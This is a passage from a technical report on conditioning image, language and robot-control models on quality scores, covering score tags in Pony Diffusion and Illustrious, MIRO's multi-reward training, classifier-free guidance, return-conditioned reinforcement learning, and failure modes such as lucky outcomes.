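In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart, the founder of PurpleSmartAI, promised that "score_9" would work by itself in the next version. The plans also included larger CLIP models for scoring, "arena-like" ratings of images, and tags for groups of similar styles. The training set would grow to about 10 million images, chosen from 30 million.

The score tag has less effect in V7 than it did before. The model card, *pony-v7-base*, lists this among the model's limitations and says that "score_9" may not improve the picture on some prompts. *Long path to V7 and beyond*, PurpleSmartAI's account of the project, describes this as part of a larger problem. V7 starts from AuraFlow, an image model that encodes text with a version of the language model T5 instead of CLIP, and some content words in V7 force a style on the picture. The word "portrait" produces something like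 a photograph no matter how many style tags contradict it, and the rest of the prompt overrides score tags in the same way.

PurpleSmartAI hasn't found the cause. Experiments with how T5 splits text into tokens, and with more varied captions, made little difference. The working theory is that the model never learned well enough which parts of a caption describe style and which describe content. Chroma, another model without a CLIP encoder, apparently has a similar problem, which suggests the encoder is a cause. The captions may also contribute. Nearly all of them were long and detailed, according to *Captioning and prompting primer for V7*, and a score tag adds little to a description that already specifies the lighting, shading and colour scheme.

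One possible remedy is to take the score out of the caption. PurpleSmartAI tried this with separate encoders for style and quality, and reports that they didn't work well unless they were present from very early in training.

PurpleSmartAI had planned to replace OpenAI's original CLIP as the scorer, but kept it because it scored real collections better than newer and larger CLIP models did in its tests. However, the original CLIP gives high scores to exaggerated contrast and plastic-looking shading, which people tend to dislike. If a scorer overrates that look, using the top label in a prompt will steer images toward it.

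### Percentiles in Illustrious

Votes can work better if a developer corrects them. In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) trained another SDXL-based model on images from Danbooru, an anime image board with detailed tags. They found that typical vote scores changed over the years and differed by content rating, from safe to explicit. So they ranked images by percentile within a moving window instead of applying one threshold to the whole collection.

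The percentiles determine the tag, and the tag's share of the data sets the limit from the earlier section on how much more likely it can make any one picture:

| Tag | Percentiles | Share of images | Greatest increase without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst quality | 0–8 | 8% | 12.5 times |
| bad quality | 8–20 | 12% | 8.3 times |
| average quality | 20–60 | 40% | 2.5 times |
| good quality | 60–82 | 22% | 4.5 times |
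| best quality | 82–92 | 10% | 10 times |
| masterpiece | 92–100 | 8% | 12.5 times |

This scheme makes the finest distinctions at the two ends of the scale, where users want them, and groups the middle scores together. The first version used 7.5 million images, so even a tag applied to 8 per cent of them has about 600,000 examples, and the top label is common enough to learn.

Each caption also has a tag for the picture's period, from "oldest" (up to 2017) to "newest". The model can learn changes in fashion from this tag, which makes the quality tag less likely to stand in for the date. Neither measure corrects for the popularity of characters or subjects. Park and colleagues removed few poor images because they wanted the model to learn rare kinds of picture, including crude drawings that look as if they were made in a basic paint program.

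### One look for every picture

Some users complain that high-score tags impose a single style. Anima, an illustration model from CircleStone Labs, accepts both vote-based tags such as "masterpiece" and scores from Pony V7's scorer. In the discussion *Pony scoring system concerns*, shiboishi objects that high scores produce a recognisable "AI slop" look, override the tag for a requested artist and spoil the intended shading. Asking for "score_6" weakens the look, but anatomy or composition suffers. CircleStone replied that the tags are optional because it drops them from a random half of the training examples.

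These are a few people's impressions, without side-by-side tests, but the complaint is consistent with how such labels are made. One person rates anatomy, composition and shading together with a single number. If the pictures that person likes tend to have both correct hands and glossy shading, users can't use the top label to request one without the other. The developer of Pony Diffusion admits that the score tags are biased, and suggests trying prompts without them when using an add-on for a particular style. CircleStone's dropout makes it safe to omit the tags, but users then lose the better anatomy too.

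CircleStone has since offered a variant for which quality tags are optional. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* (2026), CircleStone fine-tuned this variant only on high-quality images and removed the quality tags from their captions. CircleStone thus used labels for the main training and filtering at the end, so users get good pictures by default but still can't choose which kind of good picture they get.

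### Seven scores at once

MIRO gives each kind of quality its own score. Dufour and colleagues scored 16 million captioned images with seven reward models:

- Aesthetic Score rates how attractive the picture is.
- HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward predict human preferences. HPSv2 is a successor to the scorer of Wu and colleagues.
- JINA CLIP and VQAScore measure how well the picture matches its caption.
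- SciScore measures scientific accuracy.

They divided each of the seven scores into bins that hold equal numbers of images, so every image has seven bin numbers. They then trained a small network, with 0.36 billion parameters, using the flow matching described at the start of the report. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 1,024 images each, or about 32 passes through the collection. By default, images are generated with all seven scores set to the top bin and with guidance away from the bottom bins.

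The main test is GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. The other four columns give the reward models' scores for pictures generated from PartiPrompts, a public set of prompts.

| Model | GenEval | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real captions, no scores | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.212 |
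| Real captions, Aesthetic Score only | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.209 |
| Real captions, all seven scores | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 0.220 |
| Half synthetic captions, no scores | 57 | 4.96 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.211 |
| Half synthetic captions, all seven scores | 68 | 6.28 | 1.11 | 0.29 | 0.220 |
| The same model, lower aesthetic target | 75 | 5.24 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.220 |

The model conditioned on Aesthetic Score alone makes the pictures with the highest Aesthetic Scores, but it is far worse than the unlabelled model at drawing what the prompt asks for, and its GenEval score falls to 33. Perhaps few of the training pictures that score highest for beauty show a specified number of objects in specified places. The drop measures the effect illustrators complained about, that asking for beauty also brings in everything that usually accompanies it.

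The other six single-score models all got between 56 and 58 on GenEval, about the same as MIRO with real captions. So training on all seven scores does no better on this test than training on one of those six, such as PickScore. Its advantage is a high Aesthetic Score without the loss of accuracy. But including the aesthetic score still lowers accuracy somewhat. A model trained on only the other six scores got 63 on GenEval, with an Aesthetic Score of 5.05.

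Leaving out any one of ImageReward, VQAScore, PickScore or JINA CLIP lowered GenEval to between 51 and 53, which wipes out the gain over the unlabelled model, even though each of these scores produces the whole gain when used alone. It may take several of them to counteract the aesthetic score, or the differences may be partly chance. Differences of a few points deserve little weight, because the tables have no error bars and the paper gives MIRO's result on positions, one part of GenEval, as 19 in one place and 12.2 in another.

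Quality scores helped more when combined with better captions. Dufour and colleagues used a language model that can process images to write descriptions of about 200 tokens for half of the training captions. The new captions or the scores alone raised GenEval from 52 to 57, and the two together raised it to 68.

The last row of the table needed no further training. The user asks for the top bin on six scores and lowers the aesthetic target from 1 to 0.625, only a little above the middle of the data. GenEval rises from 68 to 75, while the Aesthetic Score falls to 5.24, close to that of the unlabelled models. Dufour and colleagues chose 0.625 because it gave the best GenEval result of the values they tried, so some of the gain may be luck, though seven points is a lot for a search over one setting. With a single quality tag, the user couldn't lower the aesthetic target without giving up the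 other kinds of quality too.

### Bins, late labels and cost

The choice of bins mattered little. Compared with bins containing equal numbers of images, bins of equal width gave the same GenEval score, a slightly higher Aesthetic Score and a slightly lower ImageReward.

Dufour and colleagues also tried adding the scores only for the last 50,000 of 500,000 training steps. This model scored 56 on GenEval and 6.22 for aesthetics, almost as good as the model trained with scores from the start, but its ImageReward was only 0.88, compared with 1.06. Adding scores late can therefore work, even though PurpleSmartAI's late encoders failed. MIRO's late version had the advantage of starting from a model already trained on the same images, whereas V7 had to learn many new styles at the same time.

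Scoring the 16 million images with all seven models took 369 hours on an H100, a type of graphics processor, or 131 hours without VQAScore. Writing the synthetic captions took more than twice as long as the full scoring. A developer with enough compute for only one gets the same GenEval score from either, but much higher preference scores from the quality labels.

The paper also reports that MIRO reaches the unlabelled model's final Aesthetic Score 19 times faster. The factor is 6.2 for HPSv2, 3.5 for PickScore and 3.3 for ImageReward. These figures combine faster learning with the effect of requesting high scores, because MIRO is asked for the top bin in every test, while the unlabelled model imitates the average of its data however long it trains. Images generated during training support some real gain in learning speed. A prompt for a tiger in a tuxedo gave a recognisable, attractive picture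 after 50,000 steps with scores and after 200,000 without, though this is a single example that the authors chose.

### The comparison with FLUX-dev

Dufour and colleagues also claim that MIRO surpasses FLUX-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image model from 2024, on GenEval and PartiPrompts. The result depends on how many pictures MIRO is allowed to make for each prompt. In the last column below, it makes 128, and the one that scores best on that row's metric is used.

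| Metric | FLUX-dev, one picture | MIRO, one picture | MIRO, one picture, lower aesthetic target | MIRO, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 67 | 68 | 75 | – |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.56 | 6.28 | 5.24 | 6.81 |
| ImageReward | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| PickScore | 0.229 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.229 |

With one picture from each model, MIRO beats FLUX-dev only on GenEval and scores lower on all four preference metrics. When the best of 128 MIRO pictures is compared with a single FLUX-dev picture, MIRO scores higher on three of those metrics and ties on PickScore. Any model would gain from this kind of selection, since the best of 128 random pictures is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean if scores follow a bell curve.

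Comparing the best of MIRO's 128 pictures with a single picture from FLUX-dev is arguably fair, because generating all 128 takes 532 trillion operations and generating the one FLUX-dev picture takes 1,540 trillion. Scores on metrics that weren't used to choose the picture are more convincing. When HPSv2 picks the picture, MIRO gets 74 on GenEval and 1.35 on ImageReward, both better than FLUX-dev, but its Aesthetic Score of 6.28 and PickScore of 0.225 are still lower than FLUX-dev's.

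All four preference metrics were among MIRO's seven training scores, and Dufour and colleagues prompted the model for high scores on them. High results therefore show that the model follows its labels, but they are weak evidence that people would like the pictures better, and the paper reports no comparison by human judges. GenEval is more independent because it wasn't one of the training scores.

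The paper's introduction describes the headline 370-fold saving as a saving in training compute, but the figure is the ratio of the operations each model uses to generate one picture, 1,540 trillion for FLUX and 4.16 trillion for MIRO. Part of the difference may come from picture size. MIRO was trained on pictures 256 pixels across, while Park and colleagues list FLUX at two megapixels, about 30 times as many pixels.

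Matching FLUX-dev on GenEval also doesn't require quality labels. In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on MIRO, trained models of up to about a billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs labelled only by category, such as "golden retriever". One model's GenEval score, converted to the scale used here, rose from 11 with captions of the form "an image of" followed by the category to 55 with long synthetic captions. They also altered the training images, for example by pasting part of one picture onto another, to delay memorisation and teach the model to combine objects. They report reaching the level of FLUX with about 500 hours of H100 time.

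GenEval tests whether the right objects are present and correctly arranged, which is what detailed captions teach. A small model's higher score than FLUX-dev on this test is therefore little evidence about the effect of labels. The rise from 57 to 68 is better evidence, because both models learned from the same images and captions and only one received the scores.

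## Choosing which score to ask for and how strongly

After training, the user chooses which label to request, whether to exaggerate its effect with guidance, and how many outputs to generate. The user can change all three settings without retraining the model.

### The top label or a lower one

The top label often has the fewest examples, so the network may have learned it badly. In some of Cui and colleagues' tests, a lower label did better. The top two or three labels are therefore worth comparing on prompts set aside for this purpose.

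The best label can also differ from one prompt to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem for Decision Transformer, where a low target return leads the agent to imitate mediocre play and a high one may lie outside the data. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (*Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, 2022) trained one model on 41 Atari games. No single target could suit every game, so they had the model generate its own.

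To do this, they changed the order of the training sequence. Each step contains the picture on the screen, then the return still to come, then the action and the reward. The model learns to predict the return from the picture, as well as the action from both. During play, the program takes the model's predicted probabilities for the return R and shifts them upwards:

q(R) ∝ p(R | game so far) · exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

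The returns run from R_low = −20 to R_high = 100, and κ is 10, so every 12 extra points multiply the weight by e, or about 2.7. This is Bayes' rule again, with the exponential standing for the chance that a player who gets this return is an expert. Suppose the model considers four returns possible:

| Return | Model's prediction | Factor | Chance of becoming the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 12 | 18% |
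| 30 | 0.39 | 65 | 62% |
| 60 | 0.01 | 786 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 22,026 | 0.05% |

The target is now usually 30 or 60 instead of 10, but hardly ever 100, because the model assigns that return almost no probability. The program draws a new target at every step, so the target falls if the game goes badly. Drawing 128 returns from the model's predictions and keeping the highest worked about as well and doesn't require κ.

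With the highest and lowest quarters of the results left out, the model averaged 126 per cent of human performance, and its training data averaged 101 per cent. The model beat one trained by plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. These comparisons show that asking for a high return helps, but they don't show that a predicted target works better than a well-chosen fixed one. They also come from a single training run of the largest model.

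A language model could choose its own quality label in the same way if the label came between the prompt and the answer and the developer didn't mask it. With a moderate κ, the program would then usually pick "high" for a recipe, but a lower label with more training examples for a question about Portuguese tax law.

### Scores beyond the data

If the labels are numbers, a user can ask for a higher score than any training example received. Chen and colleagues varied Decision Transformer's target return over a wide range. On every task, the returns the agent achieved rose with the returns requested, and in Pong and two of the robot tasks the two matched almost exactly. In some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model could follow targets above the best episode in the data. But its average score in Seaquest was only 2.5, against 100 for a professional, and it is much easier to do slightly better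 than a collection of very weak games than to do better than a collection of expert ones.

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) worked out how the error grows as the requested score moves further from the training data in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*. In their setting, a reward model learns from a small set of rated examples and scores a much larger set, and a diffusion model then trains on the larger set with the scores as input. The error is the gap between the score the user requests, a, and the average true score of the output.

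They bound this gap by the sum of three errors. One comes from the reward model, one from the diffusion model's imperfect grasp of the range of data it has seen, and one from outputs that fall outside that range altogether. For normally distributed data and a linear reward, the bound on the second error is proportional to

a · max(a, d) / n^(1/6)

where n is the number of examples in the larger set and d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Below d the bound grows in proportion to the target, and above d it grows with the target's square. Doubling a target that is already above d therefore makes the bound four times as large, and bringing it back down would take 4⁶ = 4,096 times as much data. This is an upper limit in a simplified model, so actual errors may be much smaller. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) derives a similar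 guarantee without a separate reward model, and there too the gap depends on how far the requested distribution lies from the data.

Yuan and colleagues' simulation showed the same pattern. The average score of the output at first rose almost in step with the target, then fell as the target rose further, so asking for too high a score can produce worse output than asking for a lower one.

They also tested the idea on Stable Diffusion. Their "true" reward was an image network with a random final layer, which happened to give higher scores to colourful scenes. A second network learned to predict this reward and steered generation towards targets from 1 to 16. As the target increased, the predicted reward rose, but the gap between predicted and true reward widened. The pictures also became more colourful and their quality got worse. This is indirect evidence about labels, because the steering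 came from a separate network and not from a label in the model's input. But it shows why a developer shouldn't use the predicted reward to choose the target.

### How guidance works

Guidance strengthens a label without asking for an unseen score. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual form, which combines a model's predictions with and without a condition. In MIRO, Dufour and colleagues compare a high label with a low one instead. At each step the network makes two predictions from the same noisy picture, v_high and v_low, and the program moves in the direction

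(1 + w) · v_high − w · v_low

The user chooses the weight w. At w = 0 this is an ordinary request for the high label.

To see what a larger w does, one can use the fact that a diffusion model's prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log-probability, which is the direction in which the picture becomes more likely fastest. The combined prediction therefore follows the gradient of

(1 + w) log p(x | high) − w log p(x | low) = log [p(x | high) · (p(x | high) / p(x | low))^w]

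By Bayes' rule, p(x | high) / p(x | low) equals p(high | x) / p(low | x) times p(low) / p(high). That last factor is the same for every output, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The guided distribution is

p_w(x) ∝ p(x | high) · (p(high | x) / p(low | x))^w

For the four outputs used earlier, suppose that raters choose between a high, a middle and a low label:

| Output | p(high \| x) | p(low \| x) | Ratio | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
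|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

At w = 1, multiplying each probability in the w = 0 column by its ratio gives 0.014, 0.056, 1.00 and 5.44. These sum to 6.51, so D's share is 5.44/6.51, or 84 per cent. D is 8.4 times as common as in the data, whereas a plain request for the label could make it at most 5.6 times as common.

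### The cost in variety

The price of this improvement is variety, which one can measure by how often two outputs from the same request differ:

| Request | Outputs that raters would label "high" | Chance that two outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 18% | 70% |
| High label, w = 0 | 39% | 70% |
| w = 1/2 | 56% | 48% |
| w = 1 | 63% | 28% |
| w = 2 | 68% | 7% |

In this example, using the label alone doesn't reduce variety. Raising w from 1 to 2 adds only 5 points of quality but removes three-quarters of the remaining variety. Real image models show the same tendency. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising the guidance weight of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 lowers two measures of diversity. Its method, which chooses the starting noise more carefully, recovers some of the lost diversity at every weight in that range.

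Guidance away from a low label can also favour bland work. Suppose a fifth output is as common in the data as D. Raters label it "high" 10 per cent of the time and "low" 0.1 per cent of the time, so its ratio of high to low is 100. At w = 1 it would be about as likely as D, and at w = 2 seven times as likely, even though raters label D "high" seven times as often. Guidance against the unlabelled prediction avoids this because it multiplies by p(high | x)^w alone. It is also gentler. In the original example, it raises D to 69 per cent at w = 1 instead of 84.

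The formula is only approximate for a real diffusion model because it describes finished pictures, while guidance combines predictions about noisy ones. Multiplying two distributions before adding noise gives a different result from multiplying them afterwards. The two predictions also contain errors, which a large w magnifies.

The same method works for text. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes it for diffusion language models. With an ordinary language model, the program can compute each next token's log-probability after "high" and after "low", combine the two with the same weights, and rescale. A very rare token can get a huge boost from a meaningless ratio between two tiny probabilities, so the program should consider only tokens that are reasonably likely after "high". Guidance roughly doubles the computation in both kinds of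 model because the network runs twice at each step.

### Guidance as policy improvement

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, connect guidance with reinforcement learning. They start from an agent's recorded behaviour and consider each action's advantage, which is how much more reward it leads to than the agent's average action in the same situation. Their guided agent chooses actions with probability

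π_w(action) ∝ π₀(action) · p(good | action)^w

where π₀ is the recorded behaviour. They prove that if the chance of the label "good" never falls as the advantage rises, the new agent does at least as well as the old one for every w of zero or more. The reason is that multiplying by a factor that favours better actions can't lower the average advantage. For quality labels, the condition is that better outputs must be at least as likely to get the top label as worse ones, which isn't true if raters reward flattery.

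Their w is 0 for no label and 1 for an ordinary labelled request, so it is one more than the weight in Dufour and colleagues' formula. In this notation, guidance with weight w has the same ideal target as RLHF with the penalty β = 1/w and the reward log p(good | action), but changing w needs no retraining.

In one experiment, the label was whether the action's advantage was at least zero. The probability that an action is good is then either 1 or 0, and raising either number to the power w leaves it unchanged, so w should make no difference. Frans and colleagues found that changing w could still improve results. Perhaps the network had left some probability on bad actions, and guidance removed it.

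In another simulated experiment, the label was a goal for a robot or other agent to reach, such as a place in a maze. A model guided with w = 3 succeeded more often than the same kind of model without guidance on 17 of 24 tasks, equally often on four and less often on three. Many of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, but some were large. In the biggest maze for a simple moving point, the success rate rose from 4 to 30 per cent with guidance. Results generally improved as w increased but sometimes worsened past a certain point, probably because the agent had moved too far from its training data. Using one network for both the labelled and unlabelled predictions generally worked better than training two.

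### Several scores at once

With several scores, a user can request a combination that is missing from the training data even if each score is common by itself. If seven scores were independent and a user asked for the top tenth on all of them, only one example in ten million would qualify. High scores occur together more often than that when they measure similar things, and less often when they conflict, as harmlessness and helpfulness can. In MIRO, lowering only the aesthetic target improved accuracy.

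In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed a rule for choosing which combination of scores to ask for. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open-weight language model, with several reward-model scores written after each prompt, to one decimal place. The user gives each score a weight for its importance, with the weights adding up to 1, and a formula turns these weights into target scores.

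Yang and colleagues choose the target scores with the highest weighted sum among those they assume to be achievable. They rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 and describe the achievable region by a curve, which for two scores z₁ and z₂ is z₁^p + z₂^p = 1. With p = 2 this is a quarter circle, so one score can reach its maximum only when the other is at its minimum. As p grows, the region approaches a square in which both can reach their maximum together. A simpler formula would place each target between the lowest and highest scores in the data, in proportion to its weight. With that formula, a user who cares equally about two scores that each run from −2 to 2 and average 0 would request only the average, 0, on each.

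| Weights | In proportion | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.8 and −0.8 | 1.7 and −0.4 | 2 and 0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |

For p = ∞, the solution is adjusted so that it still depends on the weights. Any score with at least an equal share of the weight gets the maximum target, and the others get proportionally less. The main experiments used this version because it is simple. It did about as well as p = 2, and both beat the proportional rule.

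However, the shape of the region is only assumed, so the formula can give a combination of scores that no real answer has. With equal weights, the p = ∞ version sets every target score to its maximum. A safer method would be to find the training examples with the highest weighted sum and use their actual scores as the target, since at least one real answer has that combination.

Yang and colleagues partly make up for the missing check by adding data where it is scarce. After the initial training, the model answers 20,000 prompts with one target score set at random and the others at their maximum. The reward models score the answers, and the researchers discard those that fail to exceed the 70th percentile on any score. The model then trains on the remaining answers, labelled with their actual scores, and on original examples that pass the same test. SteerLM also trains on new answers, but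 does not choose targets to explore the trade-off between scores.

On dialogue and summaries, the resulting model offered better combinations of scores than RLHF with the same weights. The same reward models supplied the labels and the test scores, which weakens this evidence. Including two rounds of new answers, the total was 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for RLHF. RLHF required a separate model for each of five sets of weights, at about 295 hours each, so a developer who needs only one set would use about half as many GPU hours as RLHF, rather than about a tenth.

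### Generating many outputs and keeping the best

A user can also generate several outputs with a high label and keep the one that a reward model scores highest or a person prefers. The label raises the average quality of the outputs, and choosing among them helps further because their quality still varies.

Guidance reduces that variation, so the best weight depends on how many outputs there are to choose from. Suppose output quality follows a bell curve, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 for a plain request, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 with strong guidance. A single guided output is better on average. But the best of four averages 2.0 without guidance and 1.9 with it, and the best of 16 averages 2.8 without guidance and 2.2 with it. This assumes that the judge can recognise the best output. If it can't, strong guidance may still be the better choice.

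The judge also affects qualities it doesn't measure. In MIRO's best-of-128 test, Dufour and colleagues chose the picture with one reward model at a time:

| Picture chosen by | GenEval | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 68 | 6.28 | 1.11 | 0.220 |
| Aesthetic Score | 63 | 6.81 | 1.04 | 0.219 |
| ImageReward | 75 | 6.28 | 1.61 | 0.223 |
| PickScore | 74 | 6.27 | 1.32 | 0.229 |

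Choosing pictures by Aesthetic Score makes them less accurate, even though the request already specified high scores on everything. Choosing by ImageReward or PickScore improves accuracy by 6 or 7 points and barely changes the Aesthetic Score.

Keeping only the best of n outputs also weakens the protection that a plain label gives against rare faults, because it can make any one output up to n times as likely. This multiplies the label's own effect, which is up to tenfold when a tenth of the data has the label. With the best of 128, a terrible output that both the raters and the judge overrate could therefore become up to 1,280 times as common as in the data. A judge that played no part in the labelling is safer because it is less likely to overrate the same outputs.

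## How the method fails and how to test for it

A user can ask for the highest score and still get poor output. The scores in the training data may reflect luck or the scorer's mistakes, and the network may not use the label or may associate it with a style instead of quality. The training loss can look normal in all of these cases.

### Lucky outcomes

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. A developer trains a model on many recorded plays, half of them safe, each labelled with its payout. Every play labelled 10 is a gamble, so a user who asks for 10 always gets the gamble and receives 1 on average, instead of the 5 from the safe option. The model has correctly learned which choice comes before a payout of 10, but the user needed to know which choice pays best on average. Guidance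 doesn't help, because the safe option never pays 10 and so its probability stays at zero at any guidance weight.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't help either. In its example, one action always scores 1. Another scores 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the recorded agent chose between them at random, two-thirds of the plays that scored 1 used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A model asked for a score of 1 reproduces that mixture, which averages 2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · 2.5 = −0.17 however many plays the developer records.

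They also prove when a request is reliable. Let s_t be the state of the environment at time t and a_t the agent's action. A perfectly trained model reaches a requested outcome consistently if and only if

p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}, outcome) = p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1})

For the method to work, knowing the outcome must not help predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A gamble breaks this rule because its payout reveals how the dice fell. Researchers usually test these methods on Atari games and simulated robots, where the same actions nearly always have the same result, so the tests hide the problem.

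In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Decision Transformer reached the target tile in 57 per cent of games, and did no better with 20 times as much data. A model trained on average returns reached it in 81 per cent. To compute these averages, Paster and colleagues group similar episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict the environment's random events, then label every episode with its group's average return. In the opening example, this would label all the safe plays 5 and all the gambles 1. The method needs a good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings. Their Connect Four results are harder to use, because the text gives Decision Transformer's best average return as 0.2 and the table gives 0.8.

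Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions for success:

- At least a share α of the recorded episodes achieved the requested return.
- Chance changes the result of an action with probability at most ε.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer.

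If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the average return falls short of the requested one by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where α is the fraction of episodes that achieved the requested return and ε measures the role of chance. With 10 steps and an ε of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if a tenth of the episodes achieved the requested return. If only a hundredth did, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because no episode can return more than 10. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when the requested return is rare and outcomes also depend on chance than when only one of these is true.

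Changing the target doesn't always help. In one of their examples, a good action succeeds nine times in ten, but the recorded agent chose it only one time in ten. The rest of the time it chose a bad action that succeeds one time in ten. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded successes, so a model asked for success chooses the good action only half the time. The only other available target is failure. Guidance does help here. With w = 2 in the notation of Frans and colleagues, where w = 1 is an ordinary request, the good action has weight 0.1 · 0.9² = 0.081 and the bad action has weight 0.9 · 0.1² = 0.009, so the model chooses the good action 90 per cent of the time.

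Coverage can also fail when the environment is deterministic. In another example, the better of two opening moves leads to a high total only if the agent then keeps repeating an action that the recorded agent seldom chose. Over 20 steps, fewer than one episode in ten billion has a total high enough to favour the better opening, and asking for a lower total favours the worse one. Methods that learn the value of each step separately avoid this because they don't need the data to contain a whole good episode.

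### When chance matters for text and pictures

A fixed judge gives a finished poem or picture the same score every time, so the luck problem doesn't arise. A mild form of it, rater noise, appears if a different person rates each item.

Conversations are different because the other person's replies depend partly on chance. Suppose a support assistant can ask a customer about a fault, which usually earns four stars, or guess the cause at once, which earns five stars if the guess is right and one star if it's wrong. If the developer labels each conversation with its final rating, a model asked for five stars will tend to guess. The same problem affects agents that browse websites or run programs, whose success can depend on whether a server responds.

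A single answer can also be a gamble if the model hasn't learned the facts. A judge might give 10 for a correct answer, 5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model's guesses are right one time in ten, the choice is the same as the agent's in the opening example. The judge's scoring isn't random, but the model can't distinguish its correct guesses from its wrong ones, so a request for 10 produces confident guesses.

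The usual sign that high scores in the training data came from luck is that the model's actual score falls when the user asks for the highest one. If the task allows it, a developer can check by repeating the actions from the top-scoring episodes. Gambles that scored 10 in the data will average 1 when repeated.

### Labelling actions by their advantage

One remedy is to label each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. In the opening example, the average payout over all the plays is 3, so a safe play beats the average by 2, a winning gamble beats it by 7, and a losing gamble falls short by 3. If "positive" means better than 3, the label covers all the safe plays and a tenth of the gambles. A user who asks for "positive" gets the safe choice ten times in eleven, and the average payout rises from 1 to 4.6. Some gambles are still labelled "positive" because the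 developer judged each play by its own result. Judging each play by the average result of its kind would exclude them.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied advantage labels to robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. The model, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Each round of training works as follows:

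1. The robot attempts the task. A person records whether it succeeded, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain before the task is complete.
3. A program compares the predictions at each moment and 50 steps later. If the prediction falls from 200 remaining steps to 120, the robot has done 80 steps' worth of work in 50, an advantage of 30.
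4. Actions above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The threshold usually makes about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts positive. Human corrections always count as positive.
5. The model trains on all the data, with the label omitted 30 per cent of the time. In use, the request is always for "positive".

Because the value function predicts an average, luck that strikes after the 50 steps doesn't affect the label. Luck within them still does.

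On espresso and the more varied laundry task, training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was about 90 per cent or higher on every task except the varied laundry. In a stricter test, where a T-shirt had to end up with its collar facing upwards, the success rate reached 97 per cent after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

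These gains don't measure the effect of the label alone, because the final models also had more data and, on some tasks, human corrections. On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues trained other models on the same data with PPO or advantage-weighted regression, and these completed far fewer items per hour. However, they started from a version pretrained without labels, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

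An independent attempt to get similar gains failed. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a related model to move a chess king between named squares in a simulator. They added the model's own attempts, with advantage labels, to a set of demonstrations. The resulting model succeeded in 30 per cent of trials when given the label "positive", 26 per cent with no label and 24 per cent when given "negative". With 1,000 trials for each figure, the 6-point difference between the two labels is unlikely to be chance. But none of the models trained with labelled attempts did measurably better than one trained on the demonstrations alone.

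Their version left out the labelled pretraining and the human corrections, although corrections from an automatic coach gave no consistent gain either. They also found that a large value function memorised its training episodes, which made its labels uninformative. A smaller one, trained for a single pass and checked on episodes it hadn't seen, avoided this. Strong guidance lowered success in the chess task to 23 per cent, and Amin and colleagues report that it can make a robot's movements too aggressive.

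### Labels that the model ignores

As an earlier section showed, using a quality label reduces the training loss only slightly. The reduction is even smaller if the prompt already predicts the label. For example, if nearly all the recipes in a collection are good, putting "high" in front of a request for a recipe adds almost no information.

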